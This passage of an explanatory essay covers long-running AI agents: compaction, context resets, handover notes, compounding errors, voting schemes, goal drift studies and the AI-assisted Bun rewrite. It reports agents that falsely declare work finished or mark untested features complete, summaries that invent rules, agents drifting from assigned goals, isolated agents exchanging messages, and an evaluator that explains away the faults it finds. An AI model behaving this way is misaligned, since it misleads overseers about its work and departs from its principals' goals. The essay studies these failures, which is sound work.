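One remedy is compaction, in which the software replaces the earlier part of the conversation with a summary and the same agent continues from there. *Slipstream* (2026) describes compaction as the dominant approach for long tasks. It cites advice from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to compact after 5,000 to 20,000 tokens for some kinds of work and 50,000 to 100,000 for more complex tasks. A token is about three quarters of an English word, so some agents summarise their work after reading and writing only a few thousand words.

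The other remedy is a context reset, in which a fresh agent starts with an empty window and learns about the project from files. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) compares this to a software project whose engineers work in shifts and arrive with no memory of the shift before. (A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, instructions and files.)

An "initializer" agent runs once. It turns a request, such as building a copy of the chat program Slack, into a list of features, a progress file, a script that starts the program, and a repository that records every change to the code. Seven Mental's *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*, a set of notes on the method, mentions a feature list with more than 200 entries. Each later agent reads the progress file and the recent changes, starts the program and checks that it still works. It then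 builds one unfinished feature, tests it, saves the change with a description and updates the progress file.

These steps respond to failures that Anthropic had seen. *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents* describes agents that tried to build everything at once and ran out of context halfway, leaving broken code with no explanation. Other agents started later, saw how much had been built and declared the project finished. Many marked features as complete without testing them as a user would. Working on one feature at a time prevents the first problem, and a list that still shows 80 unfinished features makes the second much less likely.

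According to AI Engineer, which runs conferences for software developers, the team stored the list as JSON, a strict data format, because its models were less likely to overwrite it. This gives modest protection against a changed instance that edits what its successors will read. It also takes little work. Osmani, in *Long-running Agents*, reckons that a developer can build a working agent of this kind in an evening.

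### What gets lost

Compaction, which summarises the conversation so far, keeps the work continuous but doesn't give the agent a clean start. In a later post about building whole applications, Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work early as it approached what it took to be its context limit. Compaction didn't stop this, but resetting the context did. The resets made the system slower, more expensive and more complicated, and they worked only if the handover file contained enough for the next agent to continue.

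A summary can also drop an instruction without anyone noticing. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) tested this with 20 project constraints in a conversation that a model summarised three times, with more work in between. On average, 46 percent of the constraints were kept correctly and 53 percent were lost. The lost constraints included a client's veto on the database program Redis after an accident with it, and the region where the data had to stay under European privacy law. The model carried on with common defaults and expressed no doubt, much as a chain of readers returns to its prior when the notes lose information.

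If every summary kept the same proportion of the constraints, about 77 percent, only one or two of the 20 would remain after ten summaries. Showing every agent the original wording, as in the bank example, helps with constraints that somebody wrote down at the start. It doesn't help with a constraint that comes up during the work unless the agent recognises and records it.

Summaries can also gain instructions. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) is about unsupported policies that appear in an agent's own handover summary. An invented rule looks the same to the next agent as a real one.

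### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

A model can also do better without a record of its own earlier work. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common five-letter words. At every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best in this test, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without an error.

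Small errors add up over many turns, but accuracy on each turn was also falling. To find out why, the researchers rewrote the models' earlier answers to control how many were wrong, then measured accuracy on turn 100. The largest models were still nearly perfect when all the earlier answers were correct, but they got turn 100 wrong more often as the history contained more wrong answers.

The likely reason is that a language model learns to continue a text in the most probable way, and a long list of wrong sums probably continues with another wrong sum. This is good evidence for brief episodes, because the researchers changed only the errors and kept the model and the length of the history the same. Hiding all but the last few turns improved the performance of one model, Gemma3 12B. That worked because the latest total contains everything the next turn needs, which is rarely true of a real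 project. Telling models to check their earlier answers gave mixed results, partly because the models made mistakes while checking.

Reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, didn't have the problem. Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on were as accurate after a history of only wrong answers as after a correct one. Sinha and colleagues suggest that training rewarded these models for getting tasks right, which weakened their habit of continuing a pattern. They also point out that the software deletes the model's working after each turn, which may help by acting as a small reset.

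Adding up numbers is a narrow test, but the researchers also examined failed runs from three more realistic tests of agents. They estimated that 20 to 48 percent of the failures resembled this pattern. Those figures are rough because the researchers had to judge what counted as an agent repeating its mistakes.

### A million episodes of one step each

The shortest possible episode is a single step. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues tried this in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), using the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another. The player moves one disk at a time, can use a third peg, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Each instance received the strategy, the position of the disks and the previous move. It returned the next move and the new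 position, and then its episode ended.

Suppose an instance gets each step right 99 percent of the time. It would complete 100 steps without a mistake 37 percent of the time. An unaided run of a million steps would almost surely fail, because the chance of making no mistakes is 0.99^1,000,000, which has more than 4,300 zeros after the decimal point before the first nonzero digit.

The researchers therefore had several instances answer each step and accepted an answer only when it was ahead of every other by a fixed number of votes, k. If each step has two candidate answers and an instance picks the right one with probability p, the right one wins with probability

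p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

| Lead required (k), with p = 0.99 | Chance that a step goes wrong | Chance of a million correct steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (take the first answer) | 1 in 100 | practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in 9,800 | practically zero |
| 3 | 1 in 970,000 | 36% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% |

A lead of four takes about 4.1 answers per step on average, so for about four times the price, the operators can almost certainly complete a task that would otherwise almost certainly fail.

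In the actual run, the researchers used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model without reasoning. It made fewer errors than the model in this example, so they required a lead of only three, and every move was correct. They threw away answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, since both were signs of confusion. About one in ten of the overlong answers was wrong, compared with roughly one in a thousand of the shorter ones.

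Very short episodes also mean that voting takes little compute. An instance that had to do 1,000 steps at 99 percent accuracy per step would get them all right about once in 23,000 attempts, so the voters would almost never agree on a correct answer.

But voting lowers accuracy on steps where the wrong answer is more popular than the right one. If instances pick the right answer 40 percent of the time on some step, requiring a lead of four votes reduces its chance of winning to 16 percent. This problem rarely arose in the puzzle. When Meyerson and colleagues had the model answer 10,000 randomly chosen steps twice, it never got the same step wrong both times. One step in the full run needed 18 rounds of voting, for no obvious reason. A vote among copies of one person would have this weakness wherever the copies tend to make the same mistake.

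The result also depends on the researchers having known how to divide the task into steps before they began. Every prompt included the method for solving the puzzle, so nobody had to discover it. The position of the disks works as a handover note because it is short and contains everything the next instance needs. No note that short and complete exists for a half-finished audit of a bank's software, or for most research.

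Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They distinguish having insights from carrying them out, and they tested only the second. They report promising early results from a version in which agents divide up large multiplications for themselves, but leave open which important problems can't be divided this way. Their instances closely resemble the "human transistors" that one of Christiano's critics described. The experiment shows that a million of them can follow a known method without an error, which is more than many people would have expected, but it didn't test whether they could invent the method, which was Yudkowsky's question.

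### Goals that drift, and drift that a fresh model inherits

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested for something closer to a change of aims than a wrong sum is. Their agents managed a fictional investment fund with an assigned goal, such as keeping the carbon emissions of its holdings low. News articles and emails from people connected with the fund pushed the agent towards profit instead. In a harder version, the instructions told the agent to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size and then return to cutting emissions. This version tests whether the agent starts to treat profit as an end after pursuing it as a means.

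All four models drifted to some extent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet stuck to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens, while GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 trading quarters of pursuing profit. Agents were worse at selling shares they no longer needed than at buying the right new shares.

The models drifted much less when the researchers replaced the profit phase with filler of equal length, so the length of the conversation wasn't the main cause. The researchers suspected that the agents were copying their own earlier behaviour. To test this, they replaced the agents' earlier messages with nonsense. The more nonsense the agents appeared to have written, the worse they did, which fits the suspicion, though most of the correlations weren't statistically significant.

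In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with newer models. Every model except GPT-4o-mini, included for comparison, showed almost no drift over 30 quarters despite the emails and articles. The researchers then had GPT-4o-mini run the fund until it drifted, and let a newer model take over with the full record in its context.

The newer model had the right goal in its instructions and no history of drifting, like an instance fresh from a snapshot. Even so, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction. With reasoning switched on, Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the right goal but had trouble acting on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently brought the fund back in line with the right goal. In the harder version, with 32 quarters spent on the temporary goal, only GPT-5.1 reliably recovered within ten quarters of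 taking over. The others mostly invested new money correctly but kept the inherited shares.

Some of this came from unclear instructions. GPT-5-mini fully recovered only when its prompt explicitly counted existing holdings as part of the budget. But a clear prompt wasn't always enough. In another test, the researchers reversed the goal in the prompt after 15 quarters and left each model with its own record. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently stuck to the old goal.

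These results complicate Liu's advice to keep a full record for whoever writes the next note, because a fresh instance can imitate a long series of bad decisions in that record. Presenting the record as a report about somebody else might help, since the models in the trading test received it as their own past and might otherwise have judged it more critically. The experiment didn't test this, and it used only ten runs per condition in a simple simulation. It also studied goals given in a prompt rather than values that a person holds.

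Instances can also influence one another through channels other than notes and records, and a reset protects against drift only if no such channel exists. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that agents meant to be isolated had exchanged messages.

### Half a million lines in eleven days

Real software has no equivalent of the perfect note in the million-step puzzle, but tests can serve some of the same purpose. Bun is a widely used program for running and building software written in JavaScript. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using Claude to translate it from the programming language Zig to another language, Rust. The port took 11 days and about 50 workflows, which ran many agents in parallel.

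The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes the main stage of the rewrite. Sumner ran four groups of 16 agents, each group with its own working copy of the code. They translated 535,496 lines in about two days, or roughly 8,400 per agent. Every change went through two reviews meant to find fault with it before an agent saved it.

At the end of this stage, none of the code compiled, meaning the computer couldn't turn it into a working program. There were about 1,600 errors, or one for every 335 lines of the original, and agents fixed them in about 12 hours. Some of the errors came from circular dependencies, where two parts of a program each need the other. An agent translating one file can't easily see these dependencies because they involve more than one file.

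The agents could fix the program without understanding all of it because the compiler listed the errors. Once those were fixed, Bun's tests could show whether the new program behaved like the old one. Every agent could also read the original Zig code, so one agent's misunderstanding didn't have to pass to the next. The compiler, the tests and the old code stayed the same throughout the project.

Sumner discloses that he works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and that he used an early version of the company's own model, Claude Fable 5, so his account isn't neutral. But Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files inside Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and concluded that the new Bun was running on millions of devices.

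One person, Sumner, also remembered the whole project and reorganised the agents when he noticed they were working too slowly. The port is therefore evidence about many short-lived workers under a manager who keeps his memory. An imitation that restarts every morning would have no such manager unless a human did the job.

### When there are no such tests

Anthropic's experiments with building applications from scratch show how much work it takes to replace a ready-made set of tests. Anthropic used a one-sentence prompt to request a program for making retro video games. A single agent built something that looked right, but the game didn't respond to the controls.

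A system of three agents did better. A planner expanded the sentence into 16 features, and a generator built them in ten stages. Before each stage, the generator and an evaluator agreed on criteria for finishing it, including 27 for the level editor. The evaluator then clicked through the program as a user would. This version cost more than 20 times as much. Its game worked, although one level had a wall too high to jump over.

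The evaluator was poor at first. It found real faults, then gave reasons to dismiss them and approved the work. The engineer in charge read its logs for judgements he disagreed with and rewrote its instructions, repeating this several times before he found its grading reasonable. The tests therefore came from one person's taste, applied over many runs. Visual design was harder still. He regularly preferred a version from the middle of a run to the final one, and the phrase "museum quality" in the criteria pushed the designs towards a similar look.

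Tests also miss constraints that don't affect how a program behaves. Software that uses the vetoed Redis database could pass every test that Bun-style agents might run, and so could a design that works well but serves the wrong purpose.

If the operators can check an answer mechanically, an ordinary coding agent may be good enough, and the tests keep its short episodes on course. They would want an imitation of a trusted person for questions that have no such check, such as whether a plan is wise. On those questions, a fresh instance can use only the notes and its own judgement to work out whether the project has gone wrong.

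### Longer runs make interruptions more expensive

Splitting a job into pieces has little downside when the agent couldn't have done it in one piece anyway. This was roughly true of Sonnet 4.5 when Anthropic introduced context resets for it. The next model, Opus 4.5, largely stopped ending its work early, so the engineer removed the resets and let one session run through the whole build, with automatic compaction. With Opus 4.6 he also removed the division into stages. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* uses the resets as an example of how assumptions about a model's weaknesses go out of date.

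METR's measurements suggest that AI models can complete increasingly long tasks. A model's "time horizon" is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. In January 2026, METR estimated a horizon of about three and a half hours for GPT-5, which was released in August 2025. In May 2026, it estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that its tasks were too short to measure longer horizons reliably.

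A 16-hour job split into one-hour episodes needs 15 handovers. At the rate Liu measured, a correct fact would still be correct after all of them 17 percent of the time. Better notes would improve those odds, but a single run avoids the handovers.

Developers who care only about results will therefore keep removing resets, just as Microsoft kept raising its limit on chat length. Anthropic dropped resets because the model no longer stopped early and could work coherently for longer. Neither improvement is evidence that a model's goals stay the same over a longer run.
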